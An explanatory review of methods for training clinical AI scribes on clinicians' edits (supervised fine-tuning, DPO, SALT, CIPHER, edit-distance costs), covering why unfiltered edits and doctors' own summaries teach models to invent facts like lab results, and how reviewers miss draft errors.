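> J = average of [ c(x, y) + β · log(P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)) ]

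Here y is a draft that the model writes for input x, and c(x, y) is the expected edit distance when a user corrects that draft. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from its original version, and β sets the size of that penalty. Training minimizes J.

During training, the model writes new drafts that no doctor will edit, so developers need a second model that uses the transcript and the draft to predict the edit distance. Its predictions may be far too low for unusual drafts. In their analysis, Misra and colleagues guard against this by using the highest edit distance that still fits the recorded edits, but computing that is impractical in general. They studied this method in theory but did not run it.

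In the invented example, a new draft that corrected the knee but nothing else would need seven word operations. A draft that said "Pt" but still had the wrong knee would need six, so edit distance would rate it as better. A draft that included "because creatinine is high" by guesswork would save four operations. If the doctor overlooked a draft's errors, its edit distance would be zero.

### Learning without changing the model

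Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, leave the weights alone and change the instructions instead. Their framework, PRELUDE, assumes that a hidden preference drives a user's edits and that a few words can describe it, for example "bullet points, brief". The algorithm that puts this into practice, CIPHER, repeats these steps for every new document:

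1. The program converts the document into a list of numbers that represents its content, and uses it to find the most similar earlier documents (one or five in the experiments).
2. A language model merges the preference descriptions stored with those documents into a single description.
3. The writing model gets the document together with an instruction to follow that description, and produces a draft.
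4. The user edits the draft. If the edit distance is below a set threshold, the program stores the description it has just used.
5. If the edit distance is above the threshold, the program asks the language model which preference best explains the edit, and stores the answer.

For the knee sentence, the language model might produce the description "Abbreviates 'the patient' as 'Pt' and gives a reason for the choice of drug." The first half is useful to this doctor. The second half is a plausible reading of the edit, but it would lead the software to give reasons in later notes even when the doctor had stated none. No description of a preference can capture the change from right to left, because that change corrected a fact about one patient.

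CIPHER's advantage is that users can read and correct the description. A doctor who sees "gives a reason for the choice of drug" can delete it, but nobody can find and delete a single habit in a model's weights. CIPHER also needs to store only a few lines of text for each user instead of training a separate model.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summaries and emails. GPT-4 wrote the text and also simulated the user, whose hidden preferences depended on the kind of document. Across 200 documents, the best version of CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by about 31% for summaries, from 48,269 tokens to 32,974, and by 73% for emails, from 31,103 to 8,391. With the true preferences in the prompt, the totals were 6,573 and 1,851, so CIPHER still left a good deal of editing that knowing the preferences would have avoided.

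The inferred descriptions were often wrong. For summaries, they were closest to the correct preference about half the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Two simpler methods that learned one description for all documents did worse on summaries than no learning, with totals of 57,915 and 65,218. A doctor who wants short notes for follow-up visits and long ones for new patients could have the same problem with a scribe that stores a single style profile.

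People took part only in a small evaluation. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries and preferred CIPHER's over those of the best competing method in 73.3% of cases. Three people also edited some outputs, but they followed preferences the researchers had given them.

### Combining supervision, preference and cost

An edit pair can serve as a target text, a preference or a cost, and Misra and colleagues ask which use works best under which conditions. Their analysis depends on how users edit. Let q(S | x, D) be the probability that a user who gets draft D for input x turns it into S, and let P* be the ideal model, the one with the lowest J. The central assumption, which they call the balance equation, is:

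> q(S | x, D) / q(D | x, S) = P*(S | x) / P*(D | x)

If the ideal model would write "left" 99 times as often as "right", users must be 99 times as likely to change "right" to "left" as the other way round. Users may still make mistakes, as long as their edits keep to this ratio. Misra and colleagues also assume that, whatever the draft, the user has at least some minimum probability, γ, of turning it into the ideal text.

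The balance equation justifies using DPO on edits even though the pairs are not independent samples. The same two texts can form a pair in two ways: the model writes D and the user changes it to S, or the model writes S and the user changes it to D. Comparing the probabilities of the two routes gives the chance that S is the edited version:

> P(S preferred to D) = σ( [ c(x, D) − c(x, S) ] / β )

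(The paper prints the result without dividing by β.) This is the standard Bradley-Terry model of preferences, which DPO relies on. Under this model, a text that saves more editing is more likely to be preferred.

The main theoretical result is that none of the three uses is always best. Supervised fine-tuning imitates users' edited versions of the model's drafts, which may still fall short of the ideal. After one round of editing, at most a fraction 1 − γ of the distance between the model's output and the ideal remains. That is at most 10% if γ is 0.9 but up to 80% if γ is 0.2, and collecting more edits of the same kind does not remove the remaining distance.

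In theory, DPO has no such leftover error, because it requires only that the user's edits improve the text. But the pairs must cover the kinds of text the trained model might write, and where coverage is poor, the number of examples needed rises steeply. Learning from edit distance makes sense when that distance is easy to predict and the original drafts already include some good ones. In all three cases, the bounds imply that halving the remaining error takes about four times as many examples.

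The ideal model is defined as the one whose drafts need the least editing on average, without straying too far from the original model. This definition matters for medicine because it does not require the transcript to support what the model writes. If most knee patients at a clinic had poor kidney function, the ideal draft could include a guess about creatinine.

Misra and colleagues reused Gao's two writing tasks in their experiments. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, simulated the user. A "strong" user corrected everything that conflicted with its hidden preferences, while a "weak" user corrected only a random selection. The training data contained 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user. The final test always used the strong user, on 200 documents.

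They also tried two combinations. Early ensembling trains one model on the sum of the DPO loss and the supervised loss, which discourages DPO from making the signed text less probable. Late ensembling keeps the supervised, DPO and early-ensemble models and picks one for each document. It favors the model whose drafts have been edited least so far, while occasionally choosing rarely used ones.

The table shows the average edit distance as a share of the draft's length, so lower is better. The last column shows the largest gap between each method and the best method in any one setting.

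| Method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Early ensembling | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Late ensembling | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

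As the theory predicts, supervised fine-tuning did worse when the training edits were incomplete. On summaries, its score worsened from 0.54 with the strong user's edits to 0.93 with the weak user's, hardly better than no training. DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning on both tasks when the edits came from the weak user, but it did worse than the untrained model when trained on the strong user's edits to summaries. The DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut off the repetitions before scoring.

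The paper recommends late ensembling because it has the smallest worst-case shortfall, but its lead over early ensembling (0.159 against 0.161) is well within the variation between runs. Early ensembling had the lower edit distance in three of the four settings. The pattern was similar when Llama 3.3 70B simulated the user instead.

Real clinicians probably resemble the weak user, since they edit in a hurry and leave flaws they would fix with more time. That would be a reason not to rely on supervised fine-tuning alone. But the simulated users had only style preferences and never knew a fact that the writing model lacked, so the experiments can't show how any of these methods handles an edit that adds a late blood result. Late ensembling would also need care in a clinic, because it would rate a model highly if clinicians missed its errors.

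### Synthetic edits in place of private ones

Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024) lacked real edits, which privacy rules protect, so in *SYNFAC-EDIT* they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produce substitutes using discharge instructions from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. They made pairs of summaries in two ways. In the first, GPT damaged a reference summary from the records by adding or removing facts, and the original counted as the better text. In the second, GPT tried to make a small model's summary more accurate, as a clinician correcting a draft would.

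Having GPT-4 damage good summaries worked better. With 5,000 training examples and GPT-4's edits, both DPO and SALT improved on supervised fine-tuning. Two medical students reviewed 50 summaries for factual accuracy, comparing each method's summaries with the supervised model's. For Llama 2 7B, they preferred SALT's summary in 74% of comparisons and DPO's in 60%. For a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, they preferred DPO's in 78% and SALT's in 72%. SALT's advantage over DPO in the earlier study therefore did not hold in every case.

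SALT was also sensitive to heavy rewriting. GPT-3.5 changed much more of each text than GPT-4 did. Mishra and colleagues suggest that this made it hard to line up the words correctly, so SALT rewarded and penalized the wrong ones. After training on GPT-3.5's edits, GPT-2 with SALT won only 44% of comparisons with its supervised version. Some Irvine clinicians rewrite their drafts almost completely, which would cause the same alignment problem.

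The corrections of weak drafts, which look most like clinicians' edits, were disappointing. A doctor and two medical students checked 10 samples and preferred GPT-4's corrected version in only 27% of cases and GPT-3.5's in 33%. GPT-2 still improved after training on such pairs, but Llama 2 did clearly worse than with supervised fine-tuning. Ten samples are too few for firm percentages, but they suggest that a language model's "improved" note can be worse than the draft. A training method that always marks the edited text as better would mislabel such cases.

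GPT also worked from the same clinical record as the model it was correcting, so it had no outside knowledge to add. Clinicians can make edits based on things that aren't in the record, and these corrections leave out that hardest part of the problem.

### What the methods take for granted

Jeong and colleagues criticize SALT for assuming that every clinician edit can serve as a correct answer. The criticism applies equally to supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Each of the other methods also makes an assumption about edits that clinicians' behavior contradicts.

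| Method | What it assumes about the edit | Clinical edits that break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The signed note is the right output for this transcript | The doctor adds a result that arrived after the visit |
| SALT | Deleted words were wrong, and kept words were right | The doctor cuts a true but unnecessary sentence, or skips over an error |
| DPO | The signed note is better than the draft | The doctor adds a stigmatizing term, or wording that only the insurer needs |
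| Edit distance as a cost | Every changed word matters equally, and less editing means a better draft | The doctor corrects a dose by changing one number |
| CIPHER | A preference that words can describe explains the edit | The doctor corrects the side of the body |
| Misra's analysis | Users lean toward the same ideal text, whatever draft they get | Two doctors want opposite things from the same draft |

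Some of these failures are easier to fix than others. Developers can give drug names and doses more weight than words like "the", in SALT or in the edit distance. They can also keep a doctor's abbreviations in a personal prompt, if they want the software to adopt such habits at all. Yao and colleagues recommend separating error corrections from personal preferences in this way, but admit that they cannot tell the two apart in their own data.

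Reusing old edits to train a new model is harder to justify, because a clinician reacts to a particular draft and might have changed a different one in other ways. Zhou and colleagues found that vendors differed significantly in whether edits made notes more or less certain. Differences in patients may explain part of that, since the study did not adjust for them. Still, when a company replaces its model, the stored pairs contain corrections to the old model's drafts, as they did for T5-large.

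None of these methods solves the problem of the creatinine result, because none of them includes a check against the transcript. A developer has to check both that clause and the knee correction against the transcript to treat them differently.

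## Why can training on edits teach a model to invent facts?

Training a model to write "because creatinine is high" from the transcript of the knee visit can only teach it how often doctors mention creatinine in such notes and which values they usually give, not how to look up blood results. The model may then write a likely value for a patient who never had the test.

### What a model learns when a fact is missing

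A signed note depends on the model's input, x, and on facts that only the clinician knew, z, such as a late test result. The training data contain x and the signed note S, but not z. For visits with the same input, the average loss in supervised fine-tuning is:

> average loss = − Σ f(S | x) · log P(S | x)

P(S | x) is again the probability that the model assigns to note S. f(S | x) is the share of these visits in which doctors signed S, and Σ adds up over all the notes they signed. The loss is lowest when the model's probability for each note equals that note's share. The shares, in turn, depend on the hidden facts:

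> f(S | x) = Σ p(z | x) · f(S | x, z)

Here p(z | x) is how often the facts z occur with input x, and f(S | x, z) is how often doctors who know z sign S. The sum covers every z possible with x. The best-fitting model therefore writes as if the hidden facts were those of a random patient with the same transcript.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 visits with nearly the same transcript, which mentions knee pain and ibuprofen but no blood test. In 700 of them, no result arrives and the doctor adds nothing. In the other 300, the doctor adds a creatinine result before signing: 0.9 mg/dL in 150 notes, 1.1 in 90 and 1.8 in 60. After training, the model gives a probability of 0.70 to adding nothing, and 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06 to the three results.

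The model averages the probabilities of the values rather than the values themselves, so it writes one of the values that appeared in the notes, phrased the way a doctor would phrase it. It does not write the mean of the 300 results, 1.14, which appears in none of the notes.

If the model then drafts notes for the next 1,000 such visits, choosing each ending according to its probability, about 300 drafts will contain a creatinine value. Only about 90 of those patients will have had a result, and the value will be right for about 34 of them. The other 266 drafts will contain a wrong value or a value for a test nobody did.

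Software that always picks the most probable next word would leave creatinine out here, because "nothing" has a probability of 0.70. But if doctors added a result in 60% of these visits, with the values in the same proportions, it would write "creatinine 0.9" in every draft and be right for 30% of the patients.

With these shares, the average loss on the ending can't fall below 0.92, no matter how many visits the developers collect or how large the model is. It could fall to zero if they gave the model the laboratory results. A more informative transcript would make the model's guesses more accurate, since high values are more common among patients who mention kidney disease, but they would still be guesses.

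### Do real models behave this way?

Radiology offers a close parallel. Radiologists compare a new image with older ones and write "unchanged" or "new from prior exam". *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) explains that these statements are appropriate for a radiologist who has the earlier images, but a model trained on the reports without those images learns to write them anyway. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, 2022) had already traced made-up comparisons to this cause.

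*Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) measured the effect. A text-matching program found that 43.0% of its model's reports referred to earlier examinations the model had never seen. The researchers then deleted sentences with such references from the training reports and retrained the model. The references fell by 99.8%, while a score for naming the right findings fell by 4.0%. The same program was used to clean the training data and to count the remaining references, so it could have missed the same phrasings both times. Even so, this is strong evidence that the training reports had caused most of the invented references.

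Research on general question answering suggests the same, though the setting is further from clinical notes. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that when a question went beyond a model's knowledge, the model's invented answer tended to resemble the answers in training examples that had also gone beyond its knowledge. This fits the averaging account, in which a model without the relevant fact writes what people usually wrote in such cases. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of training examples that contained facts new to the model. Models learned these examples slowly, and the more of them they learned, the more they made things up.

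*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) points out that in most such studies the model answers from memory, without a document in front of it. A scribe has a transcript, and the facts it lacks concern one patient. Some of the errors in these studies also have a different cause. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes a model that learned that "Bergadena", a made-up city, is in Greece, and then made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same thing about "Loc_fcfb42" did not cause such mistakes, apparently because the new fact interfered only with similar old ones. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also found that training on new individuals quickly damaged what a model knew about earlier ones, and that replaying older data only partly prevented this. Such forgetting could make a scribe worse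 at general medicine, but it would not explain an invented blood result.

### How often do clinicians add facts the model could not know?

Jeong and colleagues estimate that over 45% of edited notes contain an ungrounded edit. An automatic tagger flagged 57% of the 30,000 notes in their collection. One of the researchers, who has experience assessing clinical documentation, then reviewed 20 random encounters and confirmed 80%. The estimate comes from multiplying the two percentages, which gives 45.6%.

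The review confirmed 16 of only 20 cases, so the true rate of correct flags could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, which puts the estimate between 33% and 52%. The review corrects for false alarms but not for missed edits. If the tagger missed an ungrounded edit in one in ten of the notes it did not flag, the estimate would rise by about four percentage points. The collection covers only the assessment and plan, so the share of notes with ungrounded edits may be different in the history.

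A note counts toward the 45.6% if it has at least one ungrounded phrase, so a developer can use the estimate to work out how many notes would need cleaning, but not how much of their text.

### Sorting the edits

To decide which edits are safe to train on, Jeong and colleagues label each atomic edit as either clinical or about style and layout, and as either global or personal. They also label the clinical edits as grounded or ungrounded. They developed the scheme from earlier studies of clinicians' edits and from the real notes, using a program to group GPT-4o's descriptions of what the clinicians had intended. An edit can be both clinical and personal. For example, a clinician who adds "possibly" to a diagnosis changes clinical content, but may do so out of personal habit.

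The tagger is GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. It receives the draft, the edited text and all the notes the drafting model had, then lists and labels every edit. It also marks whether each ungrounded edit contradicts the input, has no basis in it, or is a doubtful inference from it. The creatinine edit would be marked as having no basis in the input.

The researchers compared the tagger's labels with those of clinicians:

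| Question about the edit | Tagger agrees with the experts | Experts agree unanimously |
|---|---|---|
| Does it change clinical content? | 18 of 24 edits (75%) | 84% |
| Does the input support it? | 75% to 80%, on 150 edits for each of three models | 63% to 65% |
| Would most clinicians make it? | 13 of 25 edits (52%) | 64% |

The tagger did about as well as a coin toss on the last question. Its answers about support are more useful, but if the experts are right, they are still wrong for one edit in four or five.

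Expert judgments are also an unreliable standard. The researchers took their labels for whether a claim was supported from *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), in which 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements about 100 hospital patients against those patients' records. Three clinicians judged each statement. For single claims taken from doctors' own summaries, they agreed 73.3% of the time, but only 33.2% of the time when at least one of them had chosen "not supported". Some of that disagreement may be over whether the record contradicts a claim or just doesn't mention it, which doesn't matter here.

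### Testing the effect of raw edits

Abridge's real edit pairs are private, so Jeong and colleagues built a substitute from MIMIC-III, the public database of hospital records that Mishra's team had used. They selected 5,821 admissions. For each, a model wrote the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay, from all the notes filed before the patient left. They used three small open models: Gemma 3 (4 billion weights), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Some admissions had more notes than a model could take in, which left between 3,302 and 4,775 training pairs per model.

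GPT-5.5 then edited the drafts in place of a clinician, using the summary a hospital doctor had written for each admission. It first corrected conflicts with the doctor's summary and added missing details, then changed the draft's layout and wording to match. A doctor had therefore documented every fact it added, but some of those facts had no basis in the notes the model had received. Nurse practitioners with hospital experience reviewed 25 of these edits and found all of them reasonable.

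The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train each model on edited versions of its own drafts. They scored the results with MEDCON, which compares the medical terms in a summary with those in the doctor's summary on a scale from 0 to 1, and PDSQI-9, a rating scheme for clinical summaries. PDSQI-9 includes an accuracy score from 1 to 5 for how well the summary agrees with the source notes. The table shows the scores before and after training on all the edits, unfiltered.

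| Model | Shared terms with doctors' summaries (MEDCON) | Accuracy score (1 to 5) | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 | 193 → 351 |
| Qwen | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 | 109 → 280 |
| Llama | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 | 257 → 499 |

After training, all three models covered more of what doctors write about but became less faithful to the notes. Two other measures of support also fell, and all these declines were statistically significant.

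Longer summaries have more room for errors, which can explain only part of the decline. Another measure, DocLens-Attribution, is the share of statements that the source notes support. For Qwen, it fell from 0.900 to 0.753, so the unsupported share rose from 10% to about 25%. The summaries were also 2.6 times as long. If the number of statements grew in proportion to length, the average summary had about six times as many unsupported statements as before.

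### Removing the unsupported edits

Jeong and colleagues next reversed unsuitable edits before training. They deleted what an edit had added, put back what it had deleted, and returned replaced words to those of the draft. One filter reverses only ungrounded edits. In the knee example, it would produce this target:

> Pt has had left knee pain for three weeks and will take ibuprofen twice daily.

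A stricter filter also reverses personal edits, turning "Pt" back into "The patient". Both targets leave out the doctor's final decision and name the drug that came up in the conversation, which is all a model with only the transcript could know. Reversal is only one way to handle such an edit.

GPT-5.5 also repaired sentences that the reversals had broken. When the researchers left out that step for Qwen, the results hardly changed.

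The researchers reversed randomly chosen shares of the ungrounded edits and retrained Qwen each time to see how much those edits contributed to the harm. The accuracy scores here are on the original 1-to-5 scale.

| Ungrounded edits removed | MEDCON | Share of the doctor's statements covered | Share of statements supported by the notes | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.253 | 0.174 | 0.900 | 3.39 |
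| 0% | 0.380 | 0.331 | 0.753 | 1.94 |
| 30% | 0.382 | 0.347 | 0.783 | 2.21 |
| 50% | 0.372 | 0.340 | 0.811 | 2.40 |
| 75% | 0.376 | 0.326 | 0.828 | 2.72 |
| 100% | 0.371 | 0.325 | 0.880 | 3.32 |

Accuracy rose with each step, while the gains in content stayed almost the same. Ungrounded edits therefore seem to have caused most of the loss in accuracy and contributed little to the gains in content. This is the most persuasive result in the paper, because the researchers changed the share of ungrounded edits while keeping the model, the training method and the admissions the same.

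A tagger's misses also matter. In the table, removing three quarters of the ungrounded edits recovered only a little over half as much accuracy as removing all of them. "100%" means all the edits the tagger identified, so some ungrounded ones probably remained even then.

Filtering limited the number of unsupported statements less than the percentages suggest. With the ungrounded edits removed, Qwen's summaries averaged 220 words, about twice the untrained model's 109, and 12% of their statements lacked support. By the same rough calculation as before, an average summary would contain about 2.4 times as many unsupported statements as one from the untrained model. That is far better than six times, but a doctor would still have more to find and delete than with the untrained model.

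The other models' summaries also stayed longer than before training. Gemma's averaged 295 words with the ungrounded edits removed and 311 with the stricter filter, while Llama's averaged 349 and 288. Qwen's fell to 177 with the stricter filter. For Qwen and Llama, the stricter filter gave the best support scores but lost some of the gains in content. The tagger probably labeled some useful edits as personal, as expected given its performance on that question.

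Eight nurse practitioners also compared summaries with the source notes for 10 admissions and judged whether the notes supported each trained model's summary better or worse than the untrained model's.

| Training data | Better supported | About equal | Worse supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Ungrounded edits removed | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Ungrounded and personal edits removed | 5 | 1 | 4 |

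These judgments agree with the automatic scores, but the sample is tiny. Even if training on all the edits made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur by chance about one time in nine.

GPT-5.5 both wrote the edits and judged which of them lacked support, so Jeong and colleagues repeated the tagging and filtering with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as a check. With Opus filtering the edits, Qwen's accuracy score after training was 2.85, compared with 1.94 without a filter and 3.32 with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 may recognize its own insertions more easily, in which case the Opus result would be the better guide to how a filter performs on edits by real clinicians.

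### Why doctors' own summaries do the same harm

Jeong and colleagues trained the three models on the original summaries from the database, which doctors had written from scratch, and all three measures of support fell for every model. This suggests that careless editing is not the problem.

The derivation predicts this, because a doctor uses facts that the model doesn't have, whether editing a draft or starting with an empty page. Chung and colleagues call this "information asymmetry". MIMIC-III has notes from intensive care and reports from radiology and cardiology, but lacks notes from ordinary wards and outpatient clinics. The doctors who wrote the summaries could read those notes, and also talked to their patients and colleagues.

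An earlier experiment shows the effect with a newer version of the database and a different kind of text. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen et al., 2024) studied the plain-language instructions that patients receive when they leave the hospital, which the model had to write from the brief hospital course. Two senior medical students checked 100 sets of instructions that doctors had written and found 286 facts that the hospital course did not support. Most were probably true, since the doctors had other sources.

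The researchers removed or replaced the unsupported facts by hand. They trained one copy of Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, on the 100 original texts and another on the cleaned versions. They then tested both copies on 20 new patients. The copy trained on the originals wrote an average of 2.60 unsupported facts per summary, while the copy trained on the cleaned texts wrote 1.55. Both left out about the same number of important facts.

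The doctors' texts averaged 2.86 unsupported facts each, so the model trained on them invented facts at nearly the rate at which doctors had added outside facts. We would expect this if the model reproduces how often doctors add such facts, although with 20 patients the match could be a coincidence. The experiment shows that cleaner training data leads to fewer inventions, but because it had no untrained Llama for comparison, it doesn't show whether training on the original texts made the model worse.

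In one example, which closely resembles the invented creatinine value, the hospital course mentioned that a patient took metformin, the diabetes drug, but gave no dose. The model trained on the original texts generated an instruction to increase the dose to 1000 mg twice a day, while the one trained on cleaned texts generated an instruction to keep taking medications as before.

Hegselmann and colleagues also tested GPT-4, putting five sample texts in its prompt instead of training it. It wrote 0.70 unsupported facts per summary with the original samples, 0.40 with cleaned samples and 0.45 with none. The difference is small, but it suggests that a model can learn to invent facts from a few examples in a prompt.

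### How a good score can hide the damage

A company that compared its new model's drafts with signed notes would have seen only the improvement in MEDCON. The signed notes contain facts from outside the input, so a model that guesses such a fact correctly gets credit for it. Even a wrong guess can get credit, because a measure of shared medical terms counts "creatinine" as a match whatever number follows it.

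Jeong and colleagues tried to prevent this. For the 100 patients whose records Chung's clinicians had checked, they removed every claim the clinicians had judged unsupported from the doctors' summaries, then scored the models against what remained. Guessing an outside fact could then no longer raise a model's score, but it still lowered the score by almost nothing. Only 27% of Qwen's statements appeared in the doctor's summary before training, and 30% did after training on raw edits. Most statements were missing from the summary both times, often because the doctor had chosen to leave out a true detail, so the invented ones did not stand out.

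Measures of general text similarity can also favor a less faithful model. For each of the three models, the version trained on doctors' own summaries scored highest on BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts, even though it was less faithful to the notes than the untrained version. Hegselmann and colleagues found a similar problem with ROUGE, which measures word overlap. An older model trained on 80,140 examples had the highest ROUGE scores, but the medical raters clearly preferred GPT-4's summaries, which shared fewer words with the doctors'. The older model had learned to imitate the doctors' texts most closely, including their unsupported facts.

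The harm showed up in scores that measure whether the model's input supports each statement. A developer needs both kinds of score, because a model could also get a perfect support score by copying one true sentence from the notes.

### How much of this applies to visit notes

The averaging argument holds for any kind of note, but the size of the effect depends on how much unsupported material the edits add. The simulated edits added a lot, expanding Qwen's drafts from 107 words to 305. In the Llama pairs, the tagger labeled about 28% of all edits ungrounded. But the Irvine clinicians mostly cut text, and the median note in the Davis pilot had 9% of its words changed. Training on real edits to visit notes would probably do less damage than in this experiment, though nobody outside the companies can test that.

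The gaps in MIMIC-III also inflate the numbers. A statement can count as ungrounded just because the database lacks the ward note that supports it, and a hospital that gave its model the full record would have fewer of these cases. For the models in the experiment, however, a missing note is no different from a fact that nobody wrote down. Many scribes have a similar gap, because they have the conversation but not the patient's chart.

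Jeong and colleagues tested only small models and trained them only with supervised fine-tuning. A larger model may stick more closely to its input, and models trained with preference learning or SALT may respond differently to edits that add outside facts.

Five of the six researchers list Abridge as an affiliation, and the company helps fund the laboratory of the sixth, Zachary Lipton. Their warning about raw edits is more believable because it is unflattering to a company that collects them. Their filter deserves more caution because they developed it themselves and tested it on edits they had simulated.

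## What does a model learn from errors that clinicians leave in?

The filter that Jeong and colleagues tested examines only the edits to a note. It can remove a creatinine result that the doctor added. But if the draft names the wrong knee and the doctor overlooks it, there is no edit to examine, and the mistake enters the training data as part of an approved note. Most of the text in a signed note is unedited; physicians in the Davis pilot changed only 9% of the words in the median note.

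### How training treats text that nobody changed

Suppose the doctor in the invented example had missed the wrong side and signed this:

> Pt has had right knee pain for three weeks and will take acetaminophen twice daily because creatinine is high.

The transcript still has "left", but the target for supervised fine-tuning is now "right". With the earlier probabilities (0.90 for "right" and 0.05 for "left"), the word adds only 0.1 to the loss, so this note changes the model very little. The change is in the wrong direction, though, because it raises the probability of a word that contradicts the transcript. SALT counts "right" as a kept word and rewards it twice, once in the draft and once in the signed note.

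DPO does the least damage here. The wrong word appears in both the preferred and the rejected text, so its effects on training largely cancel out, but the model doesn't learn to write "left" instead.

Methods that penalize edits reward a draft directly when the doctor misses an error. The doctor made seven word operations instead of eight, so the draft scores better than it did when the doctor caught the error. A second model trained on many such notes to predict edit distance will predict a low distance for any kind of error that clinicians tend to miss. CIPHER keeps its current description of a user's preferences whenever the edit distance is below a threshold, so a doctor who signs without reading appears to confirm the description.

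### Right, good enough or unread

Besides being right or unread, an unchanged sentence may be one that the doctor would have put differently but can live with.

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) observed doctors letting such text stand. Nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions from cataract patients. Three different doctors answered each question: one wrote from scratch, one edited a draft by GPT-4o, and one typed instructions for the model to revise its draft. The doctors who edited the drafts themselves changed only 34 of the 144. One draft told patients to wait a week after surgery before washing their hair in the bath. The doctor would have said two weeks, but left it because it was "not completely wrong".

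The timings suggest that the doctors read most of these drafts. They spent an average of 27.9 seconds on each draft and 50.2 seconds on each one they edited, which works out to about 21 seconds for each unedited draft. The unedited drafts averaged about 357 characters, or roughly 60 words, so 21 seconds is enough to read one once. Leaving them unedited was also usually reasonable. When other doctors rated the answers without knowing how they had been produced, they judged 14 of the answers written from scratch harmful, compared with seven of the directly edited ones.

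One week or two may make little difference to a single patient, but a developer who trains on the answer will record that the doctor approved advice the doctor doesn't give. Doctors also differ in what they approve. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment of an LLM-Powered Expert-in-the-Loop Healthcare Chatbot* (2024) describes a system that answered cataract patients and added doctors' corrections to its knowledge base. One doctor marked its advice to wait ten days before washing as accurate and complete, while another changed it to two weeks. The chatbot then gave patients conflicting answers.

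Surveys of scribe users leave the same uncertainty. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who used scribes and found that 44% noticed errors in 10 to 30% of the documentation. It also found that 41% corrected nearly all their generated documents and 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. Those who corrected the fewest may have had better drafts, had lower standards or looked less closely.

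When a draft has no recorded edits, it can be unclear whether the clinician approved it. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (2026) covers a scribe used at a large Swedish healthcare provider and made by Tandem Health, which employs some of the paper's contributors. Of 376,596 drafts, 138,196 (37%) had no recorded edits. Follow-up conversations with users suggested three explanations: some clinicians filed the draft as it was, some moved it into the health record and edited it there, and some discarded it and wrote their own note. The researchers had no data on which drafts reached the record, so they couldn't say how common each was. If a company trained a model on all 138,196 as approved text, it would include some drafts that clinicians had rejected.

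### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss by giving them drafts with known errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) did this with patient messages, in an experiment that PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians edited out the errors before "sending" the replies.

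On average, the physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error in any given draft, and only one addressed all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. In about 53 of the 80 reviews of faulty drafts, a developer would have received an approved message that still contained the error.

A doctor reviewing a scribe's note has an advantage over these physicians because the doctor was in the room and heard what the patient said. But people can defer to software even when the evidence is in front of them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement of this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested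 rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong, although they could see the images themselves.

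Training physicians to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's advice on three of the cases. Patel reports in a newsletter that these physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 23 points.

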